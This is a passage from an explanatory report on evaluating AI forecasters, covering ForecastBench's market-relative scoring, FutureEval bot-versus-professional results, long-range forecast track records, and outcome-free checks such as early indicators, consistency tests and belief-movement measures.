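| Cassi's system | 0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copier of the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copier of the price shown | −0.0076 | 70.9 |

Cassi's system therefore did better than it would have by copying either price, though it may still have started from one. The superforecasters may also have started from market prices, since their question set included them and one forecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right."

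Dominus tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each and found that 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the market. Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better than the market, and neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Dominus describes this as a test against the price forecasters were shown, but the scores it uses measure their edge over the newer due-date price. So some of the 442 may have matched or slightly beaten the price they saw. In a rougher comparison using the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries still scored no better than a forecaster who copied the price.

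Dominus also argues that the uncorrected results are a fair guide for Cassi's system and the superforecasters because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. But the Institute singled out Cassi's system because it ranked so high on many of the same questions, so its uncorrected p-value still makes it look better than it should.

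Seeing the price improved the forecasts of the benchmark's own simple models. When the organisers ran them on identical questions with and without it, the median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Even then, their forecasts were usually less accurate than the price itself.

It is harder to show that any particular entrant copies market prices. For one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. But half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and independent forecasters would often agree on those questions anyway.

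Dominus acknowledges that the Institute had already disclosed all these effects. The Institute's original paper reported that the best models had access to market forecasts and that the best model without them was less accurate. The Institute also publishes a separate leaderboard for models that don't see the market price. Its documentation explains that it subtracts the market's score so that forecasters rank above the market only by beating it. Dominus objects mainly to how others repeat the headline numbers, and recommends marking the copier's score on the leaderboard.

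### Why the superforecasters' index fell

In April 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen 4.7 points to 75.6, although they had not changed any of their forecasts.

Their edge over the market stayed at 0.0173, but C rose from about 0.056 in April to 0.077 in August because market prices were less accurate on the questions that resolved in between. The formula therefore gives 100 × (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) = 80.3 for April and 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6 for August.

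The edge of 0.0220 that Cassi's system had in August would have earned about 81.5 on April's scale, above the superforecasters' 80.3 that month. Its August index was 76.6, so comparing the two indexes directly would wrongly show people still well ahead. The drift doesn't affect rankings on market questions on any one day, because everyone's index uses the same C. But a track record kept for decades should store the edge itself, or the raw forecasts and prices, rather than an index whose scale changes.

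The index is also not a strictly proper score, though this is a smaller flaw. The Forecasting Research Institute first claimed that it was, then retracted the claim in an addendum to *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. For a single question, the square root of the Brier score is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards forecasters for stating more certainty than they have. This incentive fades when the square root is applied to an average over hundreds of questions.

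### Ten bots against ten professionals

In FutureEval, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so the human baseline is not out of date. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament held from January to April 2026, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries, petrol prices and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records on its platform and their clear reasoning, and they answered 99 of these questions.

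A new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. The professionals had three days to answer each of their questions, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid these forecasts from the bots, which answered the same questions in the last 90 minutes of the three days.

Metaculus then selected the ten bots with the best total scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer. Choosing the team on separate questions prevents bots that were merely lucky against the professionals from getting in. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members'. The head-to-head score is

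100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −15.4. Zero means equal accuracy, and negative averages favour the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
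| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer. In Q2 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms. In spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. There was no comparison with professionals between those two seasons, so the data don't show whether the bots caught up gradually or suddenly.

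The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. Wilson found no significant change between the two (p = 0.784). Together, the two scores are good evidence that the large gap of 2025 is gone, but they only weakly indicate who is now slightly better.

Good Judgment's July reply praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark current and said the professionals had always led "by a large margin." In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) published the spring results, which showed that this lead had nearly disappeared. FutureEval's professionals can also talk to one another, which addresses the complaint that forecasters worked alone. Their forecasts are hidden, but a bot can still find a related market price elsewhere on the web.

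The tie applies only to a team of the strongest bots. In the summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. Individual professionals also did better than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four.

### The Metaculus Cups

AI systems have placed higher in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that anyone can enter. It has about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's election, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the Spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second and Preseen's AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the Summer Cup still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first.

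De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, concludes that AI is now close to top human performance, though a year earlier he thought it was not. But he calls these results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head competitions. The simulation cited earlier suggests that fifty questions are far too few to rank strong forecasters reliably.

A placing in a large field is also hard to interpret because most entrants answer only some of the questions. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the Spring Cup, in the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the same bot also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

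### What parity covers

Forecasters that tied may still differ by enough to matter to a user. The confidence intervals Dominus reports imply standard errors of about 0.009 for both Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions. If those errors are independent, the true difference between the two could be anything from about 0.02 in the superforecasters' favour to 0.03 in Cassi's. An overall gap of 0.02 separated GPT-4.5 from the superforecasters in October 2025, when the Institute said people were still ahead.

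The human sample is also smaller than it looks. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset forecasts, but the dataset forecasts come from about 110 questions with several horizons each. If a forecast of a series is wrong at 30 days, the forecast of the same series at 90 days is likely to be wrong too.

Good Judgment says its clients ask about emerging risks and situations with little data, and neither test includes many questions of that kind. The company points out that even the market questions, which are supposed to be harder, include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. In FutureEval's spring season, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. This fits the idea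 that AI does best where there are numbers to analyse, but Metaculus warns that the samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

Some superforecasters expected an early AI win on ForecastBench and discounted it in advance. In the Institute's survey of superforecasters, published in February 2026, the median prediction was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes their reasons, including how much of the benchmark is data-heavy and the number of AI entries, one of which might eventually get ahead by luck.

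Good Judgment has one piece of evidence for comparing the judgement of AI, markets and people. It describes a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The *Financial Times* test was a backtest, and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year, so the test is more useful for showing how the AI reached its answers than for ranking forecasters.

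The tests also provide little evidence about long horizons. FutureEval's questions resolve within a few months. The Cassi entry is dated 10 May 2026 and passed the superforecasters on market questions 50 days later, on 29 June. When the Institute announced likely parity on 16 July, that entry could have had scores only on questions that resolved within about two months of its forecasts. ForecastBench has collected longer forecasts since July 2024, but the superforecasters' three-year forecasts will not resolve until July 2027, and their ten-year forecasts not until July 2034.

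## Does accuracy over months carry over to years?

AI systems have matched skilled human forecasters mostly on questions that resolve within a few months. Whether that accuracy carries over to a question about 2040 depends on how quickly forecasts get worse as the horizon grows, and on whether the forecasters who do best over months also do best over years. So far only human forecasters have records that cover decades, and those records are limited.

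### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Muehlhauser (2019) searched for track records of long-range forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* He read the existing studies and commissioned a new one on forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but concluded that little could be learned from them.

Many old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or wide delivery of several ordinary ones. Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for that exact year.

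Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Most studies had no simple baseline, such as a continuation of the previous trend, to show whether the forecasts were difficult. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never checked the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

An AI advisor's record can avoid most of these problems if the people who keep it write clear questions and store the probabilities. Vagueness is harder to remove. Muehlhauser admits that his own organisation's forecasts about grants were often imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible to state precisely or would take too much work to pin down.

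### Political forecasts over 25 years

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoids many of these faults. Researchers asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, with a verifiable test explosion as proof. In 1997 they also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

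Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. They counted anyone who had worked professionally on a subject as an expert on it. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The constant forecast is always the true base rate for that horizon, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Constant forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
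|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no significant difference to forecasts about borders. At 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72% to the nuclear cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts have more durable principles to work from in the physics and engineering of bomb-making than in the politics of secession.

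The raw scores get worse at longer horizons, partly because of the questions. More borders changed over 25 years than over five, which made the outcomes more uncertain. Relative to the constant forecast, skill on borders was about a third at five and ten years and about an eighth at 25. The nuclear experts' skill fell from about two-thirds at ten years to a half at 25. These figures are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places, but they suggest that the loss of skill depends heavily on the subject.

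The evidence for the experts' advantage is weaker than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. At 25 years, only five of the 42 nuclear questions had resolved yes, all involving India, Pakistan or North Korea. The test treats each country at each horizon, in each round, as a separate observation. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and spent about a minute on each country. Of their answers, 65% were zero.

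One event could also have changed the ranking. The nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if someone had used one by 2007, the experts' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year versions of this question would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

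To look further ahead, they fitted a curve to the scores, where t is the horizon in years and α and β set its position and steepness:

Brier score = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

On this curve, nuclear experts would still beat a constant 50% forecast a century ahead, while border forecasters would stop beating it just after 50 years. These projections deserve little weight because they are based on only three horizons, and a constant 50% is a very weak baseline when most of the events don't happen. The curve also rises towards 1 as the horizon grows, although anyone can score 0.25 at any horizon by answering 50%.

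Averaging forecasts helped most at 25 years. At that range, a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate method designed to combine people's different information, but the elaborate method did better at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues infer that long-range disagreement may come largely from noise. If the same is true of AI systems, asking one many times and averaging its answers should help most on long-range questions, though it can't remove errors that all the answers share.

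### Recent accuracy and views about 2100

The political study didn't test whether the best short-range forecasters were also reliable about the distant future. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed partly to examine this. Its 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, some about risks up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve and compares participants' accuracy with their long-term views.

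The correlations between people's accuracy over the first few years and their worry about 2100 were all close to zero. A donor therefore can't settle a dispute about long-term risk by siding with whoever has the better recent record, because both sides include accurate forecasters.

This doesn't show that short-range skill fails to carry over. Nobody knows the outcomes for 2100, so nobody can say whether the people who were more accurate on short-range questions also forecast 2100 better. Skill was also measured on only 38 questions, so luck explains some of the difference between people's scores, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

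In the follow-up, individual experts and superforecasters easily beat educated members of the public but failed to beat two simple reference forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend forecast. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, as many long-range questions do. An AI advisor's record on such questions should therefore include the scores of both reference forecasts. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

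### How far AI records reach

ForecastBench's first one-year forecasts came due in July 2025, but its three-year forecasts are still open. The benchmark includes questions about the same data series at several horizons, so analysts can see how accuracy on a given subject changes as the horizon lengthens.

Evaluators need to compare each score with a reference forecast for the same horizon. A market price usually becomes more accurate as the outcome approaches, so an AI system's accuracy advantage over the market can shrink near resolution even while its own forecasts improve.

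Old models can be used to test longer horizons now. For example, a model released in December 2023 can be asked, without search, about events in December 2026. Its training data can't include the outcomes, so this tests a horizon of at least three years. The questions should come from lists that people wrote before the model's release, to avoid the clues that spoil other backtests, and every possible answer must have been checkable by now. Zhang and Stadie found, over a much shorter period, that a model's advantage from fresh knowledge fades after its training cutoff, so its scores relative to human forecasters will probably worsen as the horizon grows.

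A good three-year result would be evidence only about the model that made the forecasts, which would be old by then. Its successor has different training data, reasons differently and usually searches the web, so it could be better or could have new faults. Comparing several generations of old models would give stronger evidence. If each generation that improved at one month also improved at three years, there would be some reason to expect the newest model's short-range gains to carry over too. If the gains appeared only at one month, a developer's latest tournament result would be weak evidence of how accurate its forecasts for 2040 are. Even this comparison would cover only one period of history, so the same unexpected events would affect every model's results.

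### Why skill might not carry over

Uncertainty can grow with time. Suppose a quantity tends to return to its average, and its values one year apart have a correlation of 0.8. The best possible forecast then explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variation one year ahead, but only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, ten years ahead. If the correlation is 0.98, the figures are 96% and 67%. This is why Tetlock's forecasters had a chance of predicting slow-moving subjects. Growing uncertainty limits every forecaster, but it needn't change which one is best. An advisor can stay calibrated by moving its long-range forecasts towards the base rate.

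An advisor also has to add up risk correctly over time. If an event has a 20% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it too little for longer periods. A test at a single short horizon would not reveal this mistake.

A short-range record may also be a poor guide when the long-range questions cover a different subject. An advisor may have earned its record on share prices and economic data, while a donor asks whether people will adopt a nasal spray. The nuclear and border forecasts show how much the subject can affect accuracy, even over the same horizon. Evaluators can check for this without waiting decades by asking short-range questions about the donor's subject, such as whether a spray will enter Phase 2 trials within six months.

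The most serious problem is that the patterns forecasters rely on can stop holding. A war, a new technology or a change of government can make a good record and a carefully chosen base rate misleading at the same time. Forecasters also tend to make this error together, so their agreement gives no warning. Evaluators can look for this weakness only by testing over several periods, including at least one in which such patterns stopped holding.

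### AI progress as a hard case

AI progress may be a current example. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI later reached on three benchmarks, and 2.3% to the gold-level result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Subject experts did better, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters.

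Later forecasts were often too low as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's forecasts. In 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% that September. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued.

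In the most striking case, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Alexander dates this forecast only to "earlier this summer" and doesn't name the forecasters or quote their question. The forecast had missed by 8 September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof shows that these equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November.

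Forecasters had answered similar questions before:

- Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054.
- The median expert in Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) collected these answers in August and September 2025.
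- Todd himself gave 7% by December 2027.

If the chance is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about 2% a year, the panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 6%, and a 5% chance for what remained of 2026 implies roughly 10%. The people and the wording differ, so these forecasts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that forecasters were raising their estimates too slowly.

Wording matters here as much as it did for Muehlhauser's old forecasts. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of August 2035 from 18 forecasters. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours while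 several mathematicians coordinated them without contributing as subject experts. A correct proof might therefore settle the 5% forecast and leave the Metaculus question open.

A single miss can change a reasonable person's mind without proving much. Suppose that before September someone saw a 10% chance that these forecasters badly underestimated AI and that the true probability was 30%. Otherwise, they accepted the 5%. After the proof, they should raise the 10% to

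(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 40%

That is a large change, but the forecasters' 5% is still more likely to have been right than wrong. The calculation also assumes that the question was chosen before anyone knew the answer, but Alexander chose it as an example of a failure. A fair test would include every other event to which the same forecasters gave 5%.

Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with AI forecasts. The misses are less independent than they look. If the four outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If all four depended on the same burst of progress, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of their four probabilities. Forecasters also misjudge other technologies. In the same tournament, superforecasters expected machines to capture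 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress, including *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far.

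Repeated underestimates are harder to explain away than a single one. Forecasters who learned from the misses of 2022 should by now be too high about as often as too low. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts, superforecasters and the public gave median forecasts of 3 to 4 hours for the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Todd says AI had already reached three hours in April. The underestimates could still come from one long surprise, but forecasters have had several chances to adjust to it.

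An advisor's long-range forecasts can depend on AI progress even if it avoids questions about AI. For example, faster AI research could bring new antivirals sooner, so a forecast about colds in 2040 includes an assumption about AI progress. A good record on this winter's flu admissions wouldn't show whether that assumption is wrong.

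## What can be scored before the outcome is known?

Nobody can score a forecast about colds in 2040 until 2040, but evaluators can sooner check how an advisor answers other requests. They can ask it to name earlier events that would change its forecast, answer related questions whose probabilities have to be consistent, and revise its forecast as news arrives. They can also compare its forecasts with other forecasters'. Researchers have turned each of these methods into a score. Some of the scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but a forecaster could do well on any of them and still be wrong about 2040.

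### Early indicators

Suppose an advisor gives a 7% chance that the US rate of respiratory infections will halve by 2040. An early indicator might be a trial, reported by 2030, in which a nasal spray prevents at least half of infections. The advisor thinks this result has a 70% chance if infections are going to halve and a 20% chance if they aren't. Its forecast for the trial must therefore be

0.07 × 0.7 + 0.93 × 0.2 = 23.5%

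If the trial succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the forecast for 2040 to

(0.07 × 0.7) / 0.235 = 21%

If it fails, the forecast falls to (0.07 × 0.3) / 0.765, or 2.7%.

The advisor can add a second indicator to follow a successful trial, such as whether 30% of adults in some country use the spray by 2035. The advisor gives this an 80% chance if infections are going to halve and 10% if not. The same calculation, starting from 21%, gives the second row of the table.

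| Indicator | Chance that it happens | 2040 forecast if it does | 2040 forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial succeeds by 2030 | 23.5% | 21% | 2.7% |
| Wide use by 2035, after a successful trial | 25% | 68% | 5.5% |

In 2030, evaluators can score the 23.5% forecast like any other. They can also check whether the advisor changes its forecast to 21% after a success, as it said it would. If it jumps to 50% with no other news to justify the change, the advisor either misjudged the trial's importance when it wrote the table or is misjudging it now.

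Evaluators can't yet score an advisor's view of how the trial result should change the forecast for 2040. A second advisor might also give the trial a 23.5% chance of success, but expect to raise its 2040 forecast to 60% after a success and lower it to 10% after a failure. Its current forecast for 2040 is 0.235 × 0.6 + 0.765 × 0.1, or 22%, three times the first advisor's. Both advisors will get the same score on the trial in 2030. Scoring early indicators therefore doesn't expose a forecaster who predicts the milestones well but misunderstands what they imply.

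Early data are much simpler to link to the final outcome when a quantity builds up over time. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* gives the example of a bot that predicts 15,000 flu cases from September through December. If 10,000 cases occur in September alone, the forecast is almost certainly too low. But few questions have a running total like this.

A useful indicator must be both uncertain and relevant. We can measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), the Brier score a forecaster expects when reporting a belief of p. For the 2040 forecast, this is 0.065 now and would be 0.165 after a successful trial or 0.027 after a failed one. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.059, so learning the result removes about 9% of the uncertainty on average. Researchers call this kind of reduction the value of information.

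In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters in interviews for plausible events that would shift their estimates, then wrote 75 precise questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters estimated each event's probability and how far it would move their forecast of extinction. For comparison, the study included the AI questions with the most users on two forecasting platforms.

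The most informative interview question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Learning the answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty by 6.3% on average, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = 0.025). The ratio was eleven for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but that difference was not statistically significant.

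The platform questions were an easy comparison, because most people write such questions because they are interested in the answer, not as indicators of something else. The sample was also small, and the ratings only record how forecasters expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, from 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they expected. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public make the same kind of forecast. It includes the extinction question, four of its indicators and four pairs of conditional forecasts.

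The study also found weak evidence that people who disagree about extinction risk disagree about what would count as a warning. The superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical, learned most from questions about concrete harms. The more worried experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions. An evaluator who picks the indicators may therefore favour one side without meaning to.

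Interviewing experts takes a lot of work, and AI systems might propose indicators with less effort. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 293 Polymarket questions. For each question, a model had to propose one indicator that would resolve within a given 30-day window. The paper then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the indicator resolved with the average in the 24 hours after, because the price should move if the indicator matters.

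Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average movement of 0.016 bits (a unit of information). A randomly chosen moment in the window would have scored 0.007, and the moment of the largest price movement would have scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing.

Small differences in wording had large effects on the scores. In one market, traders bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. An indicator about police identifying or arresting a suspect coincided with a movement of 0.135 bits. A nearly identical indicator also required charges. Those came four days later, when the price had mostly adjusted, so that indicator scored 0.002 bits. The test measures what traders considered important within a month, so it can't show whether an indicator is informative about the distant future.

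### Forecasts that fit together

Probabilities have to obey certain rules whatever happens, so evaluators can check them on the day an advisor gives them.

| Check | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of A and of not-A add up to 100% | 60% that a regulator approves a spray by 2032, and 50% that none does |
| Conjunction | "A and B" can't be more likely than A or B alone | 8% for wide use, but 10% for approval and wide use |
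| Conditional | The chance of "A and B" is the chance of A times the chance of B given A | 40% for approval and 15% for halving given approval, but 10% for both instead of 6% |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure violations by the profit that a bettor could make with certainty. Suppose an advisor gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. A bettor could sell the advisor a ticket on each party for 60 cents, where a winning ticket pays $1. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The researchers' measure assumes that prices shift as the bettor trades, which limits the profit. For an event given probability a, whose opposite is given probability b, the measure is

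−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give 0.01, the threshold the researchers chose for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also 10 points from 100%, but they give 0.057 because the same gap matters more near 0% or 100%.

The researchers applied ten kinds of consistency check to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles, and all had resolved by the time of the test, so they could compare consistency with accuracy. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with larger consistency violations had worse Brier scores.

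| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Each column is based on only about a dozen forecasters, many of which share a model. With twelve independent points, a measured correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. The conditional check is more convincing because it did well on both sets of questions. More capable models may be better at both consistency and forecasting, but the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, slightly less than the combined consistency measure did.

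Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions about events up to 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Evaluators can use these checks to compare forecasters today, but they won't know whether the more consistent forecasters are also more accurate on such long-range questions until the questions resolve.

If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, removing it should improve forecasts. The researchers tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini a question and its negation, then adjusting both answers to be consistent. They repeated this up to four times, and did the same with rephrased questions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks. They also didn't reliably become more accurate, since a check can detect that answers of 50% and 60% conflict without showing which is closer to the truth.

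A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional check, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second given the first imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%. But a forecaster who treats every event as an independent coin toss, and so gives 25% to any pair, passes both checks while knowing nothing about the events. More realistically, an advisor could derive all its forecasts from one detailed but mistaken picture of the world and still pass every logical check.

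FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* extends the idea from logic to common sense. Suppose a system gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but they imply an 88% chance that Austria would be a target if Russia invaded any such country, which is absurd. FutureSearch has an AI model review a system's forecasts in groups and repair such conflicts, then measures inconsistency by how many percentage points the repairs move the average forecast.

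FutureSearch compared nine systems on 1,430 questions from its backtest. The repairs moved forecasts by 0.96 points per question for the most accurate system, built on Claude Opus 5, and by 2.04 points for the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency measure, which uses no outcomes, statistically separated 26 of the 36 pairs of systems, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

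These repairs also improved the Brier scores of all nine systems by up to 0.0031, and four of the improvements were significant. The result probably differs from that of the earlier experiment because the reviewing model uses its own knowledge to decide which number is absurd. Part of the gain may therefore come from a second opinion, and part of the measured inconsistency may be disagreement with the reviewer. The reviewer is also unlikely to correct mistaken assumptions that it shares with a system.

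FutureSearch calls consistency the best available signal of which systems to trust for long-range forecasts, though its own questions resolved within weeks or months. It argues that being consistently wrong takes effort, because each forecast must look reasonable while erring in the same direction as the others. But the shared underestimates of AI progress show that forecasts can all err in the same direction without effort.

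### How much a forecast should move

A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of its own next revision. If it expects tomorrow's forecast to be 60% on average, it should already say 60% today. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this fact to test forecasters without knowing what news they received or what eventually happened.

Let p be today's forecast and p′ tomorrow's, and write E for the average over everything that might happen in between. Since E[p′] = p, the expected squared movement is

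E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

The expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p²

The two are equal, and adding up successive days extends the result to any period. A forecaster whose probabilities keep swinging without getting much closer to 0% or 100% is therefore moving too much, on average. An advisor's forecast that goes from 50% to 70%, then to 40%, then to 60% is an example of such swinging.

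| Revision | Squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 70% to 40% | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The apparent overreaction on this single path proves nothing, because the equality holds only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of forecasting whether two coin tosses will both be heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0%, a squared movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total squared movement of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, although no single path has that movement. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that, for a question that starts at 50% and runs until it resolves, a rational forecaster's total movement exceeds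 2.69 at most 5% of the time. The advisor's 0.17 is far below that limit.

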